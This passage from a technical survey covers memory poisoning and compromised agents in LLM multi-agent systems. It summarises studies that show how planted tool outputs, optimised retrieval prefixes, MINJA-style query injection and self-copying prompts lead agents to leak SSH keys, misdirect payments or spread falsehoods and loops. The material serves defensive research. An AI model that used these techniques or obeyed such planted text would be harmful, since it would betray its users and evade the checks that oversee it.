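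*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed one poisoned tool output through all three stages in five memory systems. An agent built on GPT-5.6 Luna worked through a series of tasks in office administration, travel, banking or workplace messaging. The attacker's only action was to add text to a single tool output during the first task. Each task began with a fresh context, so the text could influence later tasks only through memory.

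| Memory system | Runs that stored the poison in some form | Later tasks that retrieved it | Retrievals that the agent followed | Later tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% |

The retrieval column counts all later tasks, including those in runs that never stored the poison, so the last column is the product of the two before it. The systems differed mainly in retrieval. A-MEM searches notes of whole sessions, which are likely to contain the attacker's text. Graphiti stores the session but returns only short facts about how people and things are related. In one banking run, it stored the poison word for word but returned facts that omitted it. Mem0 was the only system that often failed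 to store the text, possibly because it uses a language model to extract facts from each session and discards the rest.

Better wording helped the attacker most at the last stage, when the agent acts on the poison it has retrieved. Yang and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite the text repeatedly, using feedback from trial runs in a separate environment. With Letta, the share of later tasks that retrieved the poison rose only from 64.9% to 72.2%, but the share of those retrievals that the agent followed rose from 23.6% to 64.1%. The share of later tasks affected therefore tripled, to 46.3%. Graphiti remained the most resistant, with its share rising from 7.8% to 9.3%.

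### Getting the record stored

The earliest attacks on agent memory assumed that the attacker could write to the store directly. The best known is AgentPoison (2024). *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as inserting records that contain a trigger phrase, so that the agent misbehaves when a later query contains the same phrase. The attacker therefore also needs a way to get the trigger into another user's query. Dong and colleagues consider both this and direct write access unrealistic for most attackers.

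Patlan and colleagues treat direct writing as one of two ways to attack memory. They describe an agent's context at time t as

c_t = (p_t, d_t, k, h_t)

where p_t is the user's prompt, d_t is outside data, k is fixed knowledge and h_t is the stored history. In direct memory injection, the attacker edits h_t in the database or log files, which requires an insider, a hacked system or badly set permissions. In indirect memory injection, the attacker sends a hostile prompt in an earlier conversation and the agent saves it. The attacker then needs no access to the database at all.

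In a demonstration on ElizaOS, an attacker planted instructions in an agent's memory indirectly, by sending it a Discord message with hostile instructions before an ordinary question. The agent answered only the question, so the exchange looked harmless, but the agent saved the entire message. When another user later asked the agent on X to transfer some ETH, it retrieved the saved instructions and sent the money to the attacker's address. Telling the model to treat outside data as untrusted had stopped a simpler attack made through a reply on X, but it did not stop this one, because the instructions now came from the agent's own history.

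How outside text ends up in memory depends on what prompts the agent to save something. Dash and colleagues distinguish four write channels:

- In an explicit write, the agent follows an instruction to save something. The instruction may come from a document instead of the user.
- In a policy write, the system prompt tells the agent to save useful information, and the agent judges that some text qualifies.
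- In a compaction write, the agent summarises a long conversation when it reaches a size limit or the session ends, and saves the summary.
- In a procedure write, the agent turns a completed task into a reusable set of steps.

An attacker can adapt the text to each channel. A direct command suits the explicit channel. A false but relevant fact suits a policy write, and it need not look like an instruction. Repeating a claim across several documents makes it seem important when the agent writes a summary. The procedure channel may be the most dangerous, because a saved procedure controls what the agent does instead of just informing it. If the agent refines its procedures with use, each error-free run can also make a hostile step look better established.

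Dash and colleagues evaluated these methods with MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 cases. Their attacker is an outsider who can plant text in web pages, emails, files and tool outputs but cannot see or edit the agent's memory. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both built on GPT-OSS-120B. For each attack, they report how often the agent stored the hostile content and how often stored content then influenced a later session. Multiplying the two rates gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

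| Attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: stored and followed | HERMES: stored | HERMES: stored and followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to save | 18.3% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 36.8% |
| Command that waits for the user to agree to something | 67.9% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 70.5% |
| Repetition before a summary | 45.1% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 59.5% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.3% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 27.2% |
| False record of a past success | 31.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
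| Hostile step in a saved procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 36.0% |

The two agents use the same language model, so the large gap between them comes from how they handle memory. HERMES saves more freely and summarises its memory once it reaches 2,200 characters. It also loads saved memory into every new session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when it decides to. These features help HERMES on long tasks but also make it easier to poison.

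The rates might differ with another model, and the test was partly artificial. In the email, web and workplace-messaging cases, the agent received the hostile text in a block labelled as untrusted outside data instead of fetching it with a tool. A real agent might not get that warning, so the benchmark may understate the danger in those cases.

### Getting the record retrieved

A stored record is harmless until a search returns it. PoisonedRAG, another attack from 2024, targeted this retrieval stage. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) describe it as an optimisation problem in which a few planted texts steer the model towards an answer the attacker has chosen, with success rates approaching 90%. PoisonedRAG corrupts the facts a system looks up, whereas their own attack, also called MemoryGraft, corrupts the agent's record of how it did earlier work.

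The MemoryGraft attacker supplies a document that looks like ordinary project notes. It contains code that, when the agent runs it, builds a memory store of 110 records describing past tasks. Of these, 100 describe sensible practice and 10 recommend unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping data checks, as proven successes. The attack relies on the agent's tendency to copy methods that seem to have worked on similar tasks, and uses no trigger phrase.

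Srivastava and He used 12 ordinary queries to test a memory-poisoning attack on a data-analysis agent built on GPT-4o. For each query, the agent searched its memory once by matching words and once by comparing embeddings, then combined up to three records from each search. A poisoned record therefore had to score well on only one of the two measures to be retrieved. Of the 48 records retrieved, 23 (47.9%) were poisoned, although poisoned records made up only 9.1% of the store.

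This result shows that a few records can take up a large share of what an agent retrieves, but it falls well short of a complete attack. Srivastava and He counted retrievals and did not measure how often the agent then took the unsafe shortcut. The attack also requires the agent to run code it finds in a document, and such an agent is already exposed to worse attacks. Finally, the attacker wrote both the sensible records and the poisoned ones, so the poisoned records did not compete with a history built from the agent's own work.

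*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval under much harder conditions, planting hostile text in 11 standard document collections and searching them with natural questions. When the hostile text was not specially prepared, the search never returned it, because genuine documents always matched the question more closely. Many earlier studies had avoided this problem, for example by having the user ask about the latest email when that email was the hostile one.

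Their solution was to divide the planted text in two. The attack fragment, D_adv, carries the instruction. The trigger fragment, x, goes in front of it and serves only to raise the similarity score. For an expected query q and an embedding model E, the attacker looks for the x that maximises

f(x) = cos(E(q), E(x ∥ D_adv))

where ∥ joins the two texts. This works because the embedding model converts the whole text into a single list of numbers, so a few words at the front can change the direction of the list while the instruction stays intact. In the example used earlier to explain cosine similarity, the query was (3, 4) and record D, at (−4, 3), scored 0. If a prefix moved record D to (2, 3), its score would rise to 0.998. It would then overtake record A, at 0.96, and take its place in the top two.

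To find the prefix, the attacker must be able to send text to the embedding model and see the numbers it returns, but does not need access to the model's internals. The search generates random prefixes, scores them, keeps the best, generates new ones that resemble those, and repeats. A prefix of ten tokens (words or pieces of words) could be enough, and the cost was as low as $0.21 per query with OpenAI's embedding models. With the prefix added, the retrieval system returned the planted text almost every time across the 11 collections and eight embedding models, even from collections of millions of documents.

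In the email test, a user asked an assistant built on GPT-4o to summarise messages on a subject that many genuine emails in the mailbox already covered. A single email from the attacker reached the top results and led the system to run a program that sent the attacker the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers. The attack succeeded in about 80% of trials. The attacker could not see the mailbox, and the user did not have to open the email.

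The attacker must know which embedding model the system uses and guess roughly what the user will ask, because each prefix is built for a particular query. Neither seems a serious obstacle in a business, since many firms use the same few commercial embedding models and employees ask predictable questions. In the supplier team, for example, an attacker could safely assume that some agent will eventually search for delivery times.

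### Attacking memory with ordinary queries

MINJA, the attack that Dong and colleagues propose, requires the least access of all. The attacker is an ordinary user who sends queries and reads the replies. They cannot edit the memory, plant documents or change anyone else's query. However, the attack assumes that the agent keeps one memory for all its users.

An attacker might want a medical agent to answer questions about patient A with patient B's data. The agent saves each query with its own reasoning and uses the most similar saved examples as a guide when a new query arrives. The attacker asks about patient A and adds a false explanation of why the agent should look under patient B. If the agent accepts this, it saves the false link as part of its reasoning. The attacker then repeats the query, shortening the explanation each time, and the agent copies the false link from its own earlier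 examples. Eventually the agent saves a record in which an ordinary question about patient A leads to patient B's data. Because that question is worded normally, the record closely matches genuine questions that come later.

Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on a shopping agent, a health-record agent and a question-answering agent, most of them built on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. In most tests, the attacker sent 15 queries, mixed at random with 50 from regular users, and the researchers then asked the agent 30 new questions. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's queries produced the false reasoning, and 76.8% of the later questions received the answer the attacker wanted. The second figure varied widely. For the health-record agent, it was 90.0% on the eICU hospital database and 57.0% on MIMIC-III, another hospital database.

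Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, questioned the attack's reported rates, which they cite as over 95% for injection and over 70% for attack success. They argued that the original tests began with an empty or nearly empty memory, whereas a hospital's agent would already hold many genuine records. When they started with an empty memory, they got success rates of 62% with GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% with Llama-3.1-8B, similar to the original result on MIMIC-III.

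They then put six legitimate records in the memory before the attack. Four were general health queries, and two were correct answers to other questions about the victim. The attack's success rate fell to 6.67% with GPT-4o-mini and to zero with Llama. The injection rate also fell with GPT-4o-mini, from 100% to 26.67%, but stayed close to 100% with Llama. This suggests that the Llama agent stored the malicious records but followed the correct examples when it answered.

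Increasing the number of attack queries from two to four made little difference, but retrieving more records for each question helped the attacker. When the agent retrieved ten records instead of three, the attack's success rate rose to 38% with GPT-4o-mini and 27.27% with Llama. A longer list of results can include a poisoned record that is not among the closest matches.

The original study partly supports this criticism. When Dong and colleagues increased the number of regular users' queries from 25 to 100, the success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on MIMIC-III but stayed above 80% on eICU and in the shopping test. None of those queries mentioned the victim, though, so the poisoned records had little competition on that subject. The re-test included two correct records about the victim, which may explain why six records weakened the attack more than 100 had in the original study.

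The re-test was limited to one pair of patients, two small models and at most four attack queries, compared with 15 in most of the original tests. It also ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, while the original used embeddings. Under edit distance, a record that mentions patient B's number is automatically a worse match for a question about patient A.

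Sunil and colleagues suggest that the attack would be very hard to carry out in a hospital system with millions of records. The total number of records probably matters less than how many concern the same subject as the attacker's. A new patient may have no genuine records to compete with a false one, however large the database is. Chang and colleagues' results show that a text optimised for retrieval can outrank millions of genuine documents. MINJA is therefore less reliable than its average suggests, but a large memory alone does not make an agent safe.

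### How long a poisoned record lasts

Yang and colleagues also tested whether an existing history weakens an attack. Before exposing the agent to the poisoned tool output, they filled its memory with about 48 harmless conversations, or roughly 500 messages. All five systems then retrieved the poison less often. The attack stopped working on Letta and affected 1.5% to 5.3% of later tasks on the other four.

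These low rates can still add up over a run of many tasks. With Memora, the attack affected 5.3% of later tasks but succeeded at least once in 45.2% of runs. The per-run rate is the relevant one for an attacker who needs only one fraudulent payment.

Without the added history, the poison's effect faded with four of the systems over runs of up to 60 tasks, but with Letta it held steady at about 15% of tasks, even more than 30 tasks after the attack. Letta has a core memory that it supplies in every session, so text stored there does not have to be retrieved by search. The added history may have stopped the attack on Letta by keeping the poison out of this core memory.

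A poisoned record can also produce copies. If an agent retrieves a false instruction, acts on it and saves an account of the task, the memory holds a second record that supports the first. With the optimised text and A-MEM, about half of the tasks that retrieved any poison retrieved both the original and later copies. A further 13% retrieved only later copies, so deleting the original after those copies were saved would not have protected these tasks. The agent may also treat several records that agree as an established practice.

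Unlike a false tool output, a poisoned record stays in the store as evidence, but it can be hard to recognise. The memory system may have reworded it or kept only part of it. In a MINJA attack the agent itself wrote the record, and Dong and colleagues found that the embeddings of poisoned and genuine records were too mixed for a simple similarity filter to separate. Unless the system saved the record's provenance, an investigator may know that a delivery time is false but not whether it came from a hostile web page, a dishonest user or an honest mistake.

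The table compares the three routes, with the tool attacks listed separately because they leave different evidence.

| Route | What changes | When it takes effect | How long it lasts | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | One agent's standing instructions | At the next call or session | Until someone restores the original | A difference from the approved prompt |
| Tools: false output | The text that a tool returns | When the agent reads it | Until it leaves the context, unless the agent saves it | The text in the tool log, if the log keeps full outputs |
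| Tools: altered description | The text that tells the agent when and how to use a tool | When the agent next loads its tools | Until someone replaces the description | A difference between two versions of the description |
| Tools: misused permission | The purpose for which the agent uses its authority | When the agent acts | The action ends at once, but its result may be permanent | An authorised action in an ordinary log |
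| Retrieval memory | The records available to later tasks | When a later task retrieves the poisoned record | Until someone deletes the record and any copies | The record itself, often reworded and of unknown origin |

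## How one compromised agent disrupts the others through messages

A compromised agent can disrupt its team without touching any shared store, because the other agents read its messages as part of their normal work. The disruption can take several forms:

- **A chosen wrong answer.** The team reaches the particular false result that the attacker wants, such as recommending one supplier.
- **Generally worse work.** The team makes more mistakes, and the attacker doesn't care which ones.
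- **Loops and wasted resources.** The agents repeat steps or keep arguing until they run out of time or money.
- **Actions outside the task.** The agents do something nobody asked for, such as emailing a customer list to a stranger.

An attack can succeed at one kind of disruption and fail at another. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (*Breaking Agents*, 2024) built an agent that managed a Gmail account and tried to make it either repeat its last action in a loop or carry out an irrelevant action. When the hostile command was part of the user's instruction, the loop worked in 90% of cases and the irrelevant action in 75%. When the command arrived in an email, the loop worked in 20% of cases and the irrelevant action in 60%. Testing only for loops would have made the agent look fairly safe from hostile email.

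### A false delivery time without shared memory

Suppose the supplier team has no shared database, so its agents can influence one another only through messages. Supplier A delivers in 30 days and supplier B in 14. The compromised researcher tells the analyst that supplier A delivers in 10 days.

The analyst has no other source for the figure. It ranks supplier A first and sends the writer a comparison table with a line saying that A is the fastest. The writer puts this in the briefing. The reviewer checks the briefing against the analyst's table, finds that they match and approves it.

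The false claim became more convincing as agents passed it along. It began as one figure from one website and reached the reviewer as the analyst's conclusion, supported by a table. Promptfoo's *Cascading Agent False Consensus*, a vulnerability database entry, describes the same pattern in teams built on GPT-4o, where agents cite and reuse one falsehood until the team accepts it.

The claim reaches the customer only if it passes every step. If the analyst accepts it 90% of the time, the writer keeps it 90% of the time and the reviewer misses it 60% of the time, the attack succeeds in about 49% of attempts (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6). But a reviewer that sees only the analyst's table will miss the error almost every time, which raises the success rate to about 81%. To be a real check, the reviewer needs its own source, such as the supplier's contract, and the authority to hold back the briefing.

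### Topology, speaking order and the final decision

The researcher is dangerous because it comes early in the chain and supplies facts that the rest of the work depends on. A compromised writer would have fewer agents to influence but could write the false claim directly into the briefing.

Speaking order determines whether honest agents form a view before they hear the false one. If the reviewer looks up the delivery time before reading the draft, it can check the researcher's figure against what it found, but if it reads the draft first, it may only look for reasons to agree.

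The aggregation rule then decides how many agents the attacker must win over. Suppose five agents vote, one of them is compromised, and each of the other four independently adopts the falsehood with probability p. The vote goes wrong if at least two of the four adopt it:

P(wrong) = 1 − (1 − p)^4 − 4p(1 − p)^3

If p, the chance that an honest agent believes the falsehood, is 0.1, the vote goes wrong about 5% of the time, compared with 10% if one honest agent decides alone after hearing the falsehood. If p is 0.3, the vote goes wrong 35% of the time and the single agent 30%. At 0.6, the figures are 82% and 60%. Voting therefore lowers the risk of a wrong decision when p is below about 0.23 and raises it when the falsehood is more convincing than that.

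The formula assumes that the honest agents make independent decisions, which may not hold if they share a model.

### Evidence that a team can correct a bad member

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides much of the evidence on team structure. It tested six existing agent systems, two for each of three structures. In linear systems, work passes one way from agent to agent. In flat systems, agents exchange messages as equals. Hierarchical systems also have a higher-level agent, such as a judge that decides the answer after two agents debate. The tasks were writing code, solving trick arithmetic problems, translating ambiguous sentences and judging which of two chatbot answers was better. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

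The researchers used two methods to make one agent faulty at a time. AutoTransform uses a language model to rewrite the agent's profile so that it still does its job but introduces errors that are hard to spot. This resembles a real compromise of the system prompt. AutoInject alters the agent's outgoing messages without changing the agent itself, which gives the experimenter exact control over the number of errors. By default, it puts errors in a fifth of the lines or sentences of every message.

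Performance fell by 5.5% in the hierarchical systems, 10.5% in the flat ones and 23.7% in the linear ones. The ranking was the same for both models and both methods. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's advantage to the higher-level agent, which sees several versions of the same answer and can reject a bad one.

The ranking is more reliable than the exact figures. The paper's conclusion gives the hierarchical drops as 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, which does not fit an average of 5.5%. The paper tested only two systems per structure, so other differences between the systems could also explain part of the gap. For example, one of the flat systems has two agents, so the faulty one was half the team.

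In the hierarchical systems, the faulty agent was always a debater or a problem-solver, never the judge. Corrupting agents that give instructions to others, which was tested in one flat and one linear system, did more damage. In the linear system, the coding score was 26.8 with a faulty coder and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. A hierarchy probably protects a team only while the agent at the top is uncompromised.

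Agents can often catch errors but don't unless told to. In a three-agent coding team, AutoTransform cut the score from 76.2 to 43.3. Huang and colleagues then told every agent to challenge the others' work and added an inspector that checked and corrected all messages, which brought the score back to 75.0. This test assumed the inspector was honest.

Some injected errors improved the results. In one case, an obvious mistake led a second agent to ask for a correction, and the rewrite also fixed an older mistake that nobody had noticed. An attacker would avoid mistakes that obvious. In another case, a comment claiming that someone had already fixed a bug was enough to make agents in all six systems accept the faulty code.

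### The claim about six malicious agents out of seven

In November 2025, *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* reported that teams of seven agents could still reach the right consensus with six malicious members, far beyond the classical one-third bound. These teams answered 70% to 90% of grade-school mathematics questions correctly, depending on the topology.

However, the "malicious" agents were faulty, in Lee and colleagues' terms, rather than adversarial, because they weren't trying to mislead anyone. They ran GPT-3.5-turbo, the honest agent ran the stronger GPT-4o-mini, and all the agents were prompted only to give a solution. The test used ten questions per subject, chosen because the stronger model tended to get them right and the weaker one often did not.

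The six "malicious" agents were right more often than not. In the fully connected team, 62.86% of the agents had the right mathematical answer before any discussion, an average of 4.4 out of seven. Even if the honest agent was always right, the other six must have been right about 57% of the time. A simple majority vote would often have been correct from the start.

Results were less encouraging on safety questions, which test whether a model responds appropriately to sensitive requests. The teams answered 10% to 90% of these correctly, depending largely on the honest agent's position. In a star network, the team answered 90% correctly with the honest agent at the centre and 10% with a weaker agent there.

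In a second, harder experiment in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, only one of the seven agents began with the right answer. A classifier used each model's internal activations to estimate how likely its answer was to be correct. Agents adopted answers from more confident neighbours, and the team chose the answer with the highest average confidence. The team was right on all ten questions in both subjects and every topology. In the star with a weak agent at the centre, only two of the seven agents ended with the right answer, so a majority vote would have failed.

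This is a good result for the aggregation rule, but someone who controls the software running an agent could report any score they liked.

Lee and colleagues tested that weakness with newer models, using four agents built on GPT-5, two on GPT-4o and one adversary that gave poor answers and claimed to be completely certain of them. All seven could communicate directly. On 30 commonsense questions, the agents' average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3% when they followed the most confident agent. The single adversary did far more damage than six weak but honest models had done. Having the agents score their neighbours' answers themselves prevented this damage, and accuracy began and ended at 69.5%.

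### Why checkable answers help

A group of agents can catch wrong messages more easily in mathematics because its members can redo the work. One of the ten questions in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* is to find the price of 12 concert tickets at $40 each, with 5% off every ticket beyond the tenth. The answer is 10 × $40 + 2 × $38 = $476. An agent whose neighbour sends the answer $480 can repeat the calculation and see that the neighbour left out the discount. It could not check a claim about a supplier's delivery time this way. Agents that work independently are also more likely to agree on the right answer than on the same wrong one.

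But Huang and colleagues found the largest losses in code, which is also checkable. Performance fell by 22.6% in code, 9.9% in mathematics, 5.4% in judging text and 4.7% in translation. The scoring partly explains this, because one wrong line can make a program fail its tests, whereas one poor phrase barely lowers a translation's score. Huang and colleagues note that other agents often overlooked errors in subjective tasks because those tasks have no strict standard of correctness, so the small loss in translation does not mean that the agents caught more errors.

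A checkable answer helps only if something in the team checks it. One of the coding systems ran its programs through a compiler, and errors that broke the language's rules had little effect on it. In most of the systems, errors that left the code valid but made it do the wrong thing did more harm.

The team must also act on what the check finds. In another test by Lee and colleagues, one adversary joined six honest agents, built on small Qwen models, that were solving problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Although these answers were as easy to check as any, the confidence rule reduced accuracy in the fully connected team from 61.9% to zero. The honest agents had been able to solve many of the problems, but the rule led them to give up correct answers.

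### Messages that copy themselves

An instruction can spread between agents simply because they obey it, whereas a falsehood spreads only if they believe it. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) describes hostile text that agents copy to one another. The attacker plants the text in an email, a PDF or a web page. The text instructs the first agent to drop its task, assigns later agents jobs according to their roles, and has every agent except the last include the full text in its next message. It can also carry a running note in which agents collect data. The last agent leaves the text out, so the user sees only the result.

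The test teams worked in sequence. The first agent read the outside document, and later agents had roles such as strategist, summariser, editor and writer. Lee and Tiwari compared the copying text with a simpler version that only told the first agent to pass one instruction to the second. They also compared global messaging, where every agent saw the whole history, with local messaging, where each agent saw only part of it.

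Copying helped the attack most when agents saw little of the history. With local messaging, the simpler version often failed to get past the second agent, while the copying version continued down the chain. The copying version's success rate was still about 20% lower than with global messaging, because the attack ended if any agent failed to pass it on. In the supplier team, a simple instruction from the researcher would probably stop at the analyst, but text that copied itself could reach the writer, which the researcher never messages.

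Copying did not always help. With global messaging and GPT-4o, it raised the success rate by only about 14% for scams, malware and false content. For data theft in teams of more than three agents, the simpler version without copying did about 8% better on average. Data theft already required several agents to cooperate, and having to copy the text gave each of them another chance to make a mistake.

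Attacks succeeded more often with GPT-4o, the more capable model, than with GPT-3.5. When the copying attack failed, GPT-4o had ignored it in 66% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5, whose other failures included doing nothing or copying the text incorrectly. GPT-3.5 was often too unreliable to carry out the attack, but this protection will not last as models improve. Huang and colleagues similarly found that a rewritten profile reduced performance by 11.4% with GPT-3.5 and 18.2% with GPT-4o, apparently because GPT-4o was better at following instructions to make subtle errors.

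Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that chatted in random pairs, starting with one compromised agent. The text reached all agents in the 10-agent towns after an average of 4.7 turns and all agents in the 50-agent towns after about 11. It spread this fast because it also got each agent to rate it as an important memory. Without a high rating, agents soon stopped recalling the text, and the infection died out after about three turns.

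### Loops that pass from one agent to another

Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from completing their tasks without asking them to do anything obviously harmful. In a simulation of 144 tasks with single agents, a command to keep repeating the last action raised the failure rate from 15.3% to 59.4% with GPT-3.5 and from 9.1% to 32.1% with GPT-4. The agents judged whether they had completed each task, although the researchers checked a sample by hand.

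In the next experiment, the attacker controlled one agent that sent messages to another. When one email agent wrote to another, the loop attack succeeded in 30% of cases and the irrelevant-action attack in 50%. When an agent that analysed spreadsheets sent its results to an email agent, the rates were 80% and 75%.

The spreadsheet agent had ignored every hostile command the researchers hid in its files, but once the attacker controlled it directly, it passed the commands to an agent that obeyed them. An agent's resistance to hostile text is therefore a poor guide to the danger it poses to other agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) states more generally that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents".

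Loop attacks are also hard to recognise as attacks. Zhang and colleagues asked the agents' own language models whether various commands were harmful or broke the rules. The models flagged every command to steal data but none of those that caused loops or irrelevant actions. Repeating a search or sending an email is normal work for an agent and does damage only when it happens too often or for no reason.

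These attacks are from 2024, and current models probably resist the exact texts used. However, *Share-Borne AI Virus* showed that newer models still have the underlying weakness. Microsoft reports that in its experiments with a simulated marketplace of agents, failures spread as quickly as useful information, and one agent's reliability did not predict how the network behaved.

### Why the results conflict

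Some of these experiments suggest that a group corrects its bad members, while others suggest that one bad member can ruin the group. The experiments differed widely in how the bad agent behaved, and they measured different outcomes.

| Study | What the bad agent did | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Made subtle errors in its work | Fall in the quality of the final result | 5.5% (hierarchical) to 23.7% (linear) |
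| *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, first experiment | Gave a weaker model's ordinary answers | Questions the team got right | 70–90% in mathematics, 10–90% in safety |
| Lee and colleagues, commonsense test | Gave poor answers and claimed certainty | Average accuracy of the agents | From 69.0% to 14.3% when agents followed confidence |
| Lee and Tiwari, simulated towns | Passed on text that copied itself | Agents infected | All agents, in towns of 10 to 50 |
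| Zhang and colleagues, two-agent tests | Passed on commands to loop or act wrongly | Attacks that worked on the next agent | 30–80% |

How much a compromised agent disrupts the others probably depends most on how it behaves. The studies in which groups did best used agents that made mistakes, and such agents do not press their errors on others or adapt when challenged. A lying agent does more damage if the other agents trust what it says about itself. Instructions that copy themselves are a different problem because they turn honest agents into attackers and can remove the honest majority that a vote depends on.

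The choice of measure widens the gap. A count of infected agents is a poor guide to the final answer, and a serious attack may lower average quality only slightly. If the supplier team produces 100 briefings and the attacker corrupts only the one that decides a large contract, average quality falls by at most 1%.

The supplier team might therefore correct a wrong total from the coder, because the analyst can add up the figures again, but still accept a false delivery time or forward a hostile instruction. There is reasonably good evidence that groups correct their members' honest mistakes in checkable work, but the evidence is weak for deliberate attacks, which few of the experiments that found such correction included.

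### The 87% claim

Articles on agent security often repeat the much more alarming claim that a single compromised agent poisoned 87% of downstream decisions within four hours. Rotalabs, which researches agent memory, attributes the figure to a December 2025 simulation by Galileo AI, a vendor of monitoring tools for agents. Rotalabs does not say how many agents or which models the simulation used, what the task was, or what counted as a poisoned decision, and its reading list includes nothing by Galileo.

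Two other articles, Nino's *AI Agent Memory Poisoning* and CyborgNinja1's *87% Compromised in 4 Hours*, instead credit the finding to Obsidian Security, as cited by Vectra AI, and introduce it in almost identical words. Intelligibberish's *Multi-Agent AI Systems Fail Up to 87% of the Time* (2026) repeats the four-hour claim, but its title presents 87% as a general failure rate.

Two statistics may have been confused. Plushcap, a site that summarises company blog posts, reports that a Galileo article gave failure rates of 41% to 86.7% for multi-agent systems without proper orchestration. The higher figure rounds to 87%, but it measures how often systems fail, not how far one attacker's influence spreads, and the match could be a coincidence. A post by Galileo (2025) from the same December uses a hypothetical example to describe errors cascading between agents, in which three agents build on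 one misunderstood financial calculation.

No known source describes the simulation's method, so the 87% figure should not count as evidence. The four-hour figure also means little without that description, because some teams complete one task in that time and others complete thousands.

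## Why a shared vector database extends the attacker's reach

A compromised agent that can only send messages can influence only its neighbours, and only until someone shuts it down. With a shared vector database, it can save a record that any agent may read when searching for the record's subject, even after the compromised agent has been shut down.

Five mechanisms extend the attacker's reach. Many agents can read a single malicious record. The record outlasts the attacker's access, travels outside the message topology, and loses its source. The agents it influences may also write new records that support it. A team can have some of these mechanisms without the others. For example, an agent's private memory lets a false record last for months but gives it only one reader.

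### Memory links

Xiong and colleagues describe the path of a record with memory links, which they keep separate from the graph of who can message whom. A memory link is a dependency that a memory operation creates between two parts of the system:

e = (u, v, m, a, t)

Here u is the source and v the target, either of which may be an agent or a store. The record is m, the round is t, and a is one of five actions:

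- **Write:** an agent saves the record.
- **Promote:** the record moves from a private store to a shared one.
- **Retrieve:** a search returns the record.
- **Reuse:** an agent other than the writer takes the record into its context.
- **Update:** the system changes what it holds about the record, such as a trust score.

A series of these links forms a path, which doesn't have to follow the message graph. In the supplier team, the researcher never messages the writer, but the researcher's delivery time reached the writer through the links (researcher, database, m, write, Monday) and (database, writer, m, retrieve, Thursday).

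Promoting notes from a private store to a shared one can expose agents that the attacker never targeted. If the researcher agent keeps a false delivery time in its private store, only that agent is misled. If the system then shares any note that looks useful, the whole team can find the false time without further action by the attacker.

### One write, many readers

Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, defines poisoning for a knowledge base K that n agents share. Agent i decides by a function

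d_i(q, Retrieve(K, q))

where q is its query and Retrieve(K, q) is the set of records that the search returns. The attacker inserts a record k* so that, for some target query q*, Retrieve(K ∪ {k*}, q*) contains k*. All n decision functions take K as an input, so one insertion can affect any agent that asks a suitable question. A message changes only what its recipient reads.

The definition does not cover how often agents ask suitable questions, which determines how far the record reaches in practice. An exposure is one occasion on which a record enters another agent's context. The expected number is

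exposures = readers × queries per day × share on the subject × chance of retrieval × days

As an illustration, suppose the compromised researcher stores one false delivery time for a supplier, and the record stays in the database for 30 days. Each of the five other agents makes 20 queries a day, 2% of the queries concern that supplier's deliveries, and the search returns the false record for 80% of those. The expected number of exposures is 5 × 20 × 0.02 × 0.8 × 30 = 48, compared with one from a single false message sent by the researcher to the analyst.

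| Change to the example | Exposures |
|---|---|
| No change | 48 |
| Two other readers instead of five | 19.2 |
| 5 queries a day instead of 20 | 12 |
| 10% of queries on the subject instead of 2% | 240 |
| 10% chance of retrieval instead of 80% | 6 |
| Deletion after 3 days instead of 30 | 4.8 |

Comparing the database with a single message overstates how much the database extends the attacker's reach. A researcher that stayed compromised for the whole month could send 20 messages a day, and if 2% of them concerned the supplier, the analyst would receive 12 false ones. The database would then produce four times as many exposures instead of 48 times as many, and the gap might be smaller still if the analyst passed the claim on. With the database, however, the attacker would need access to the researcher only once.

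The chance of retrieval will also probably fall from 80% as the team adds genuine records about the supplier, because these compete with the false record for the top three places. If the chance halved every ten days, the month's total would be about 21.

An exposure does harm only if the agent follows the record and later checks miss the error. Yang and colleagues measured a rate of 23.6% for agents using Letta, or 64.1% with optimised text. At those rates, 48 exposures would mislead an agent about 11 or 31 times. Several of those errors might fall in the same briefing, and the reviewer might catch others. But a single exposure could decide a large contract.

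### After the attacker has gone

Disconnecting a compromised agent stops its messages but does not remove the records it has already written. Suppose the firm replaces the researcher five days after the researcher stored the false delivery time. If nobody deletes the record, 40 of the 48 exposures are still expected over the remaining 25 of the 30 days.

The delay also helps the attacker avoid discovery. Xiong and colleagues note that a record may look like a harmless task note when an agent writes it and become dangerous only when another agent uses it. Someone investigating a bad briefing in June may find nothing suspicious in June's messages, and the logs from March, when the researcher read the hostile page, may no longer exist.

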